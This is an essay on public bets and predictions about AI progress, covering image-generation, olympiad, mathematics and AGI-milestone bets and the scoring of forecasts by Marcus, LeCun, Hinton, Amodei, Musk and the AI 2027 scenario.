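The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later Alexander announced, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, that Google's Imagen had passed with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. His readers protested, and Surge AI, which employs people to label data and evaluate models, offered to check. It first asked its workers to guess the prompts from the pictures alone. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or a cathedral. Ten workers then compared each picture with its prompt. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, the ten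 split evenly over the best llama, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. In a further comparison with DALL-E, some pointed out that the cat prompt is ambiguous, since the man might be the one wearing the hat.

Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
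| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had counted 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern |

Users of a prediction market had put a 62 per cent chance on a win by the end of 2023, and some were furious when the outside judges, Surge AI, refused to award it. But the judges' strictness made the final result more convincing, because ten tries per prompt is a lenient rule. If the prompts are equally hard, a model that draws such scenes correctly only once in 15 attempts has about an even chance of passing each prompt, and so of winning the bet. According to Alexander, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, which a model that was right half the time would do once in 32 runs.

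### What five pictures can show

Marcus (2022), who had no part in the bet, objected in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that five items are too few, and that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best one. He pointed to Winoground, a published test of 1,600 items in which a system must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". None of the models its creators tried did much better than chance, while people scored about 90 per cent. Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence", and that Google had not manipulated him, since he had asked around for someone to run his prompts.

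In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but disputed the implication in Alexander's opening sentence that this showed AI had mastered compositionality. His main reason was that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in training data, or a company could have trained a model specifically to handle them. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row when he asked it to draw five characters on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle.

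The suspicion about training data is reasonable, but Marcus's own tests count against it as a full explanation. He also asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds up a red basketball resting on a blue frisbee, a prompt that had not been circulating for three years, and GPT-4o got it right. The improvement therefore extended to new scenes of roughly the same difficulty, but not to those where Marcus added more unusual parts. Alexander found the same limit when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that the analogy is imperfect because the model still has access to the prompt.

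Vitor lost a bet about five scenes, but that did not refute the larger claim about "truly solving" compositionality. Alexander's larger claim is that understanding is just the matching of deeper patterns. Losing the bet would not have refuted that either, because he could have said that the deeper patterns were a year or two away.

Marcus ended by predicting that such failures "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027", which he attributed to limits built into language models. That deadline is about 13 months away. The failures he published date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's image generators, and by his own argument about public prompts, they can't serve as the test. He set no pass mark, but he says that in less than an hour he found half a dozen failures obvious to a teenager, which can be used as one. Anyone can spend an hour trying new prompts on the best current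 model and count the failures.

### A gold medal and one bit

Yudkowsky's best-known bet on AI progress is with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. They had been arguing about whether AI would transform the world gradually, as Christiano expected, or in a sudden jump. They struggled to find a near-term event they disagreed about, but settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano treated as 16.

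They staked no money. Christiano proposed to keep score in bits instead. Take the probability that each person gave to what actually happened, divide the larger by the smaller, and take the logarithm to base 2:

- if an AI could win gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit
- if none could, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit of evidence is a factor of two, so an observer who trusted both men equally beforehand should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal. One toss of heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has heads on both sides rather than being fair. Without a medal, Christiano should get only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight, because both men had expected that outcome.

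The scheme is fair in that each man expected to gain by his own estimate. Christiano expected about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1) and Yudkowsky about 0.05 (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). Bits from independent bets can be added, so a series of small bets could eventually show who has the better judgement. Christiano did not want anyone to take the single bit too seriously, and agreed that doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky would be unreasonable because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

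In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Readers of the original exchange argued briefly about whether this met every condition of the bet, but it is hard to see which condition Yudkowsky still needed to win.

Yudkowsky gains the one bit, but neither forecast was good. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The log ratio compares the two men only with each other, so Yudkowsky would still have gained exactly one bit if they had said 2 per cent and 1 per cent.

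The medal is also weaker evidence about AI than either of them might have hoped. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25. Problem 6 was rated 50, a rating only two other olympiad problems have had since 2000, and no AI system found even the right final answer. Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and the 2025 contest had no problem rated slightly higher that could have shown a modest improvement. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability. The models had one submission each and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no program could check.

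Christiano had foreseen something like this in 2022, when he warned that a gold medal was a noisy test because at least one easy paper was likely to turn up over four years. He was more confident about the hardest problem, and gave AI less than a 4 per cent chance of solving it under the same conditions. Yudkowsky never bet on that, so the result on problem 6 doesn't count for or against him.

The gap closed within a year. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100 per cent on the 2026 olympiad, including the hardest problem. By then expectations had risen a long way, and *Hurtling through 2026* treated a solution to that year's hardest problem as the low end of what AI might achieve.

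None of this settles whether change will be gradual or sudden. AI solved four problems in 2024, five in 2025 and all six in 2026, which looks rather gradual, as Christiano would expect, though his forecast dates were far too late. Yudkowsky could reply that he expects the sudden jump later, when AI starts to improve itself.

### Sceptics who gave up early

In April 2022 someone on the forum LessWrong wrote that there was more than a 30 per cent chance of AI systems reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this badly overstated, and offered to bet up to $1,000. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu listed seven milestones:

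- over 80 per cent on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam
- over 90 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems
- over 80 per cent on a set of competition programming problems
- an olympiad gold medal
- a training run that used $1 billion of hardware or more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations
- a robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes at about human speed
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

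They offered two bets, that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026 and that no more than one would happen by the start of 2030. Two readers accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, staking $500 against their $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500.

Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid. In a retrospective, Barnett found nearly all of his milestones easier than he had supposed. Random guessing gets 25 per cent on MMLU. He had believed what people said about MATH until he downloaded it and estimated that about 80 per cent of its problems were routine. He still thought he had been right about the robot handling dishes. Three years after the offer, AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the robot and Tesla ones.

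Several readers pointed out that the offer did not contradict the post it responded to. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30 per cent chance can sensibly decline an even bet on it, and can think the seven milestones are more likely than that without thinking catastrophe is near. Money in 2030 is also worth little to someone who expects disaster first. Barnett later wrote that he thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, and had taken it because at 3 to 1 he needed only a 25 per cent chance of winning. People who saw two sceptics challenging others to bet, and ignored the odds, would have overestimated how sceptical he was, so a bet can also create false beliefs about what others believe.

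Besiroglu then changed sides. In March 2025 he bet the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt $250 against $750 that AI would soon do first-rate mathematics. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), his question on the prediction market Manifold, sets out the terms. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, an AI system can write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 volumes of *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The system must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will be the judge.

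Litt judged his own bet, which looks risky, but he was stricter with himself than the terms required. In July 2025, after the olympiad medals, he was still cautious about AI. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, he asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." Alpöge and Claude had one sixteen months later. But by February 2026 Litt was already writing "I now expect to lose this bet", as Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reported. He conceded that August, after OpenAI released solutions to ten open questions, with more than three years to go and although he did not think any AI system had yet met the terms.

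In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explains why he lost. He had expected slower progress, and he had wrongly assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models do excellent work in a small part of mathematics and still lack many human skills, but they are so superhuman in other ways that they can make up for the missing ones. The second mistake is more interesting than the one about timing, because Litt had chosen the *Annals* paper as a sign of general mathematical ability, and the systems could write one without having that ability.

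### Marcus's ten tasks

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Marcus and Ernest Davis drew up five tests, of which AI would have to pass at least three: understand films, understand novels, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, reported that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, had matched the stake and others had raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk had not replied.

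Marcus took the silence as a sign that Musk lacked the courage to accept. But $500,000 is a trivial sum to Musk, and he may simply have ignored the challenge on Twitter. Four of the five tests later became part of a bet that someone did accept.

That person was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They left out cooking because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Judges acceptable to both will decide, and a task counts if AI could do it with no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

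At face value, odds of 10 to 1 mean that Brundage was at least 91 per cent sure he would win. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance and Brundage 17 per cent, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Brundage would score about 2.4 bits more than those forecasters if he won and about 3.2 bits fewer if he lost, so this bet could be much more informative than the olympiad one. But each man promised to give his own stake to charity whoever wins. The loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation, so the odds are a weaker guide to what either man believes.

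At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks. The judges won't rule until the end of 2027, so any tally before then is an estimate.

| Task | Estimated standing, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Open. The judges must decide what counts as knowing when to laugh |
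| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | Probably the easiest. Metaculus forecasters gave 99 per cent for something similar before 2030 |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything | Open. One obvious invention is enough to fail |
| 4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Open. The choice of games could decide it |
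| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Open, but simple to check, since the judges can look up each case |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Close on size, less so on "bug-free" |
| 7 and 8. Write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Doubtful, and a matter of literary taste |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, on the strength of mathematics |
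| 10. Turn proofs from published papers into a form a computer can check | Close |

On the sixth task, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). This work would take people weeks or months, and the agents did it "not perfectly, but better than most people expected". The same piece reports how Claude Opus 4.6 did in February 2026 on 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. It solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Marcus used the word "reliably" in the bet, so that difference matters, though AI can change a lot in ten months.

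The ninth task has two strong candidates, both in mathematics. The first is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which develops a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed such a solution existed. The second is the Riemann proof, but Alpöge supplied some of the ideas, so the requirement of "little or no human involvement" may rule it out. The judges will also have to decide whether proving a theorem is a scientific discovery and whether it shifts a paradigm.

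On the tenth, Litt complained that the original wording was unfair to AI, because a published proof may rely on hundreds of pages that nobody has yet translated. Davis and Litt worked out a softer version, in which the AI must translate all of 20 papers that rely mostly on existing libraries of checked mathematics. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* uses the wording from the Musk offer but requires three quarters of one year's proofs, and its traders put the chance of that at 83 per cent. Marcus's one sentence now has three pass marks (any proof at all, 20 out of 20, and 75 per cent), so a system could easily pass one version and fail another.

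The structure of the bet favours Marcus. If AI does every task except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel ones, it scores seven and Brundage loses. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, Brundage would need about an 89 per cent chance on each to justify a 91 per cent chance of winning. They are not independent, since a better model would probably improve at everything, but AI still has to do at least one of the three tasks that very few people can do. Both men agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality, but Marcus would win at seven, which would also be fairly strong evidence.

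### Who bet, and what the losers did

None of these bets involves LeCun, Hinton, Bengio or Amodei. Marcus has one, against someone who shares his worries about fast progress. Yudkowsky has bet against Christiano and against the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him in advance and collects his winnings if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* concerns the same question, with a deadline at the end of 2027. The other bets were between bloggers, forecasters, academics and anonymous readers. Marcus complained in 2022, with some justification, that Alexander had picked the weakest opponent available, "someone known only as Vitor", though Vitor had offered to bet.

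The side that expected faster progress won all four of the bets that are now settled: the pictures, the olympiad, the seven milestones and the *Annals* paper. Part of that record comes from how such bets work. If one person bets that something will happen by 2030 and another bets that it won't, the first can win in any year, while the second has to wait for the deadline, so the bets settled before then will include too many wins for the fast side. Barnett and Litt conceded early, though the other two bets ran to term. The fast side has also been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does, and rates the prediction false.

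Most of the losers changed their minds. Barnett had expected AI to transform the human condition around 2070, and moved his median date to 2047. He insisted that his basic picture was the same, since a program that does brilliantly in exams may still take decades to change the economy. Besiroglu went further and bet on the other side. Litt revised his view of what it takes to do good mathematics. The bets don't deserve all the credit, because people who offer to bet are probably readier than most to admit mistakes, and all three were watching the same progress as everybody else. But the terms committed them to specific claims that could prove wrong, and Barnett discovered how easy MATH was only because he had staked money on its being hard.

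Few of the bets tested the claims that divide the famous opponents. They were about whether AI could do a certain thing by a certain date, which bears on Marcus's claim about reliability but hardly on his claims about symbols and understanding. Marcus and LeCun would find it difficult to arrange a bet about language models now, because both would want the same side. They could instead bet on what engineers need to build into AI systems. In 2018 Marcus proposed a robot that assembles IKEA shelves from the instructions. The two could name a judge and wait for the first robot that does this in a stranger's house. Marcus would win if its engineers had built explicit symbolic machinery into the model, and LeCun would win if the model had learnt everything it needed.

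## Whose public predictions have held up?

Hinton, LeCun, Amodei, Musk and Marcus have all made public predictions, though the first four have not bet against their critics. Several people have tried to score those predictions, with very different results. Marcus gave himself 7 out of 7 on one list of predictions, while a critic gave him 3.25.

### Two thousand claims

The largest exercise is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt (2026), which covers the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. The user had AI models extract every testable claim, 2,218 in total, and score each one against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The data are in a public GitHub repository, marcus-claims-dataset.

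The breakdown by topic is more useful than the overall verdict. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, Goldblatt said the evidence supported 57 per cent of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucination (language models confidently stating invented facts), or about 68. It contradicted 41 per cent of his 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI, or about 26. Goldblatt found Marcus's specific technical points sharp, but thought the evidence most strongly contradicted his claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often as the contradictory evidence accumulated.

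Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims separately. ChatGPT sorted them into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documents. Claude used its own judgment on each claim and recorded only a verdict, without reasons or sources. The published figures come from Claude's run. Goldblatt reports that the two runs agreed on the clearest groups and differed on marginal cases, but no person checked the verdicts. When a reader asked why Claude had accepted that Tesla's product names potentially cause deaths, Goldblatt pointed to crash investigations but could not say whether Claude had relied on them. He accepted that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

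Machine scoring could be biased in either direction. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT to list the predictions of Zitron, another prominent AI critic, and then read the posts it linked to. ChatGPT had misread some of them, and its mistakes generally made Zitron look wrong when he wasn't. Nobody has measured whether the same happened to Marcus. Someone could easily check by drawing a hundred claims at random, having one of his admirers and one of his opponents score them, and seeing how often each agrees with Claude.

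The choice of claims probably matters more than the choice of judge. One reader found, among the "supported" claims, that "a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is true but counts as much as a claim about the future of deep learning. Repetition also distorts the total. If a writer makes one true claim in nine posts and one false claim in a tenth, this method gives him 90 per cent, though he was right about one thing out of two. Another reader suggested scoring chains of claims, so that a true premise would count for less when it supports a false conclusion. That would probably lower Marcus's score, since his critics mainly complain that he starts from real errors and concludes that the industry will collapse.

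### Seven out of seven, or three and a quarter

Marcus also grades his own predictions. In March 2024 he tweeted seven predictions for the year, and at the end of the year, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction, considered which version fitted the year better, and gave a score between 0 and 1.

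| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Right | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right, with a possible asterisk | 0 |
| Price wars | Right | 1 |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage) for anyone | Right | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 |
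| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Right | 0.1 |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 |

Marcus defended the second prediction, that 2024 would bring no massive advance, by pointing out that GPT-5 never arrived, although its fans had expected it all year, and that the new models were only incrementally better than GPT-4. He added a caveat for o3, which OpenAI announced in December but had not released. Habryka thought the opposite prediction obviously fitted better, because OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He considered this the biggest advance since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI had also published o3's results before the end of the year.

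Marcus replied that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that Habryka gave him no credit for taking the risk of naming an explicit test. Prediction markets partly support him. In January 2024 traders put the chance of GPT-5 by the end of the year at 76 per cent, and in May the median forecast was still December. If the odds were about even when Marcus tweeted, he could have gained up to one bit on the crowd, as much as Yudkowsky gained on Christiano from the olympiad. But his test depended on a product's name, and the advance came under another name, so the prediction he put in brackets came true while the one it was meant to explain did not.

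Habryka's method has its own weakness, because it isn't always clear what the opposite of a prediction is. He took the opposite of "modest lasting corporate adoption" to be adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. Marcus would be right anywhere between those extremes, but Habryka still marked him wrong because every company seemed to be rushing to put AI into its products. Marcus replied that trying AI is not the same as adopting it, and that many companies had tried it without getting the return they expected. Habryka was counting companies that started using AI, while Marcus was counting those that kept using it, and after one year nobody could know how many would. One reader sided with Marcus on almost all seven predictions and was surprised to be doing so.

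For 2025 Marcus made 25 predictions and sorted them into three levels of confidence, which is a better practice. By his own count, 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions were correct. Several of them were very safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and power consumption would rise. He also made three separate predictions that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue to "haunt" generative AI, and these were likely to be right or wrong together.

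The count also leaves out the medium-confidence forecasts, including one that the valuations of big AI companies could well start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. Marcus had already admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when he doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding. At the end of 2025 he predicted that people would remember it as the year the bubble peaked. In November 2026, after a steep fall in the markets, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares went on sale two weeks later in the biggest stock-market launch on record.

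His best forecast came in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, when he predicted deaths associated with chatbots. He dates the first to 2023. He concedes that the effects of misinformation have so far been smaller than he feared.

### The table

LeCun's best-known failed prediction is that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He made this prediction in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast because he believed that no text in the world explains this. Within about a year, models trained on text were answering questions about this correctly, and any chatbot does so today.

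The models also get it right when the table becomes a tray and the object becomes a row of glasses, so they probably didn't just learn the answer from the text of the interview. Writers seldom state the rule, but they often rely on it, as when a waiter trips and the glasses break. A system that has to predict the next word in millions of such stories does better if it has picked up the rule.

This miss is more serious than a wrong date because LeCun chose the example to illustrate a principle, that knowledge nobody writes down cannot be learnt from writing, and the example contradicted it. Text still may not be able to teach everything about the physical world. A chatbot that can predict that the glasses will fall may be unable to carry them, and LeCun's current work on world models is mainly about the knowledge needed for physical tasks like that. A fair version of his forecast would name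 a physical skill and a date.

### Radiologists, code and superhuman AI

Hinton made his most famous forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now", he said, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he allowed ten years at most for this to happen. Those ten years are now up, and the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

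The economist Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. There are three claims here: AI would read scans better than people, so hospitals would need fewer radiologists, so nobody should train any more of them. The first could be true and the others false, because radiologists do more than read scans and hospitals may order more scans once each one takes less time. According to The Decoder, Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, but he maintained that the direction was right and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. By June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he was recalling a different forecast, that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. That version clearly failed. The original forecast, that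 AI would read scans better than people, is harder to assess because he didn't say which scans he meant or who would judge.

Gans also remembers that Bengio and Rich Sutton, another prominent AI researcher, were on the stage and neither objected. The advice was the most dangerous part, because if hospitals had followed it, they would now be short of the specialists they are hiring.

Amodei's forecast about programming had a much shorter deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this "false in the relevant sense" when the six months ran out, adding that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Amodei had also said that AI might be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, he later said that the 90 percent forecast had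 come true inside Anthropic, then softened this to many teams there. He had not said whether "the code" meant Anthropic's code or the world's.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so if he meant those companies, he was only slightly early. More importantly, the change has been smaller than one would expect from his figure. If programmers only wrote code and AI took over 90 per cent of it, they would work ten times as fast. But they also have to decide what to build, review it, and find out why it broke. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI made them about twice as fast at coding. In an earlier randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, using the tools of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer with AI than without it.

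Musk's dates have changed more than anyone's. In 2022 he thought AGI would probably arrive by 2029. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure", which gives him until the end of this month. He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". If that means every task, a single ordinary task that people still do better is enough to refute him, and Litt found many such tasks within mathematics, even for systems that write excellent papers. Musk went from "probably" to "for sure" when the slip in his previous date should have made him less confident.

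### A scenario with numbers in it

In April 2025 a group that included Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over all coding work and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. The writers deliberately included numerical predictions, which they graded in early 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace.

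The story's predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October, not in June as predicted.

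The score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the forecasters chose to average within each category first, which lowered their score to a range of 58 to 66 per cent. The Marcus dataset has no such correction, so its 120 remarks about hallucination count heavily in the results.

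Other assessments of the scenario have been more favourable. In autumn 2025 *Checking in on AI-2027* put it only about a month behind. The lowest component score, 17 per cent for how much AI speeds up AI research, has also been disputed. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that it was so low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting speed-up. By the end of 2025, AI had roughly reached the level they had originally assigned to a year earlier. By mid-2026 the group had raised its overall figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of that rise came from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been among the worst misses. The group was open about this, but the change in the overall figure is therefore not a measure of acceleration.

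The forecasters also found most of the story's non-numerical predictions on schedule, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because people with opposing views made similar predictions. *AI 2027* expected the AI agents of 2025 to be impressive in selected examples "but in practice unreliable". Marcus, in his own list for the year, expected them to be endlessly hyped "but far from reliable". Both claimed success, although *AI 2027* ends in superintelligence and Marcus thinks the technology is going nowhere near it. Barnett, who lost the bet on seven milestones, expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes until around 2029" even though he did not expect the economic upheaval. The scenario and its doubters disagree about whether AI will automate its own improvement. The writers estimate that, at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the progression from full coding automation to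 superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

### Forecasters with fixed rules

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold or a deadline. The next edition marks each one as a hit, partial hit or miss and gives a reason. The writers never edit the predictions' wording afterwards. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial hit counts as half.

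Marcus's 16 out of 17 is about twice the report's hit rate, but a hit rate means little without the odds at the time, and neither Marcus nor the report gives probabilities. The report deliberately predicts events that are unlikely in any given year, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions that everybody else gives a 20 per cent chance. She gives each of them 50 per cent, and five come true. Under the scheme from the olympiad bet, she gains log₂(0.5 / 0.2), or 1.32 bits, on each hit and loses 0.68 on each miss, so she finishes about 3.2 bits ahead of the crowd. Another forecaster makes ten predictions that he and the crowd both give 95 per cent, and gets nine or ten right. He gains nothing, because his probabilities were the same as the crowd's.

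The report did better on what AI companies would do (75 per cent, with half credit) than on investment and geopolitics (38 per cent each). Those last two categories had four predictions each, so one different result would move either score by up to 25 points. The writers think they get the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They think a forecaster should lose points for being early, whereas Hinton and Amodei have asked for credit for getting the direction right.

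Self-grading can be strict or absurdly generous. The report gave its 2024 predictions five out of ten, when some readers thought it could have justified seven. Luu checked the predictions for which the futurist Ray Kurzweil is said to have been 86 per cent accurate, and found that 7 per cent were. Hostile graders can be unreliable too. Luu describes a Reddit user on a forum for AI enthusiasts who listed, among Zitron's failures, a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu, who found Zitron wrong about nearly everything else, left this prediction out because it could hardly fail, and I think that was right.

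On 1 January 2018 the sceptical roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year for 32 years. He is a quarter of the way through. In early 2025 he added five predictions for the following ten years, but gave them no specific dates.

A survey avoids the problem of who picks the questions, because everyone answers the same ones. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast a set of benchmark scores and revenues for the end of the year, and Epoch AI published the results jointly with the organisers and the AI Futures Project. Respondents overestimated the models' score on SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88 per cent against an actual 81, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. If Marcus, LeCun, Hinton and Amodei filled in the same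 survey every January, it would take them an hour each, and we would learn more from their answers than from the existing scorecards.

### Right about different things

*2025 in AI predictions* graded twelve forecasts about that year. Ten were false or mostly false, and nine of those ten expected too much of AI. The only one it marked plainly correct was Marcus's prediction that no system would do more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. Yet the side that expected faster progress won all four of the settled bets. Part of the reason, according to the grader, is that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to be the ones who expect a lot to happen. The bets also had longer deadlines, and most were about whether AI could do something at all.

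The critics have been good at identifying AI's current faults and predicting whether they will last another year. They have done badly when they named something that AI would not learn. In 2020 Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could do most of them. He then published 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could do most of those. The general complaint that language models make silly mistakes still stands, because nobody has said how rare the mistakes would have to be for it to be false. The proponents were right that the abilities would come and that people would pay for them, but wrong about when, and about how quickly hospitals and software teams would reorganise around them.

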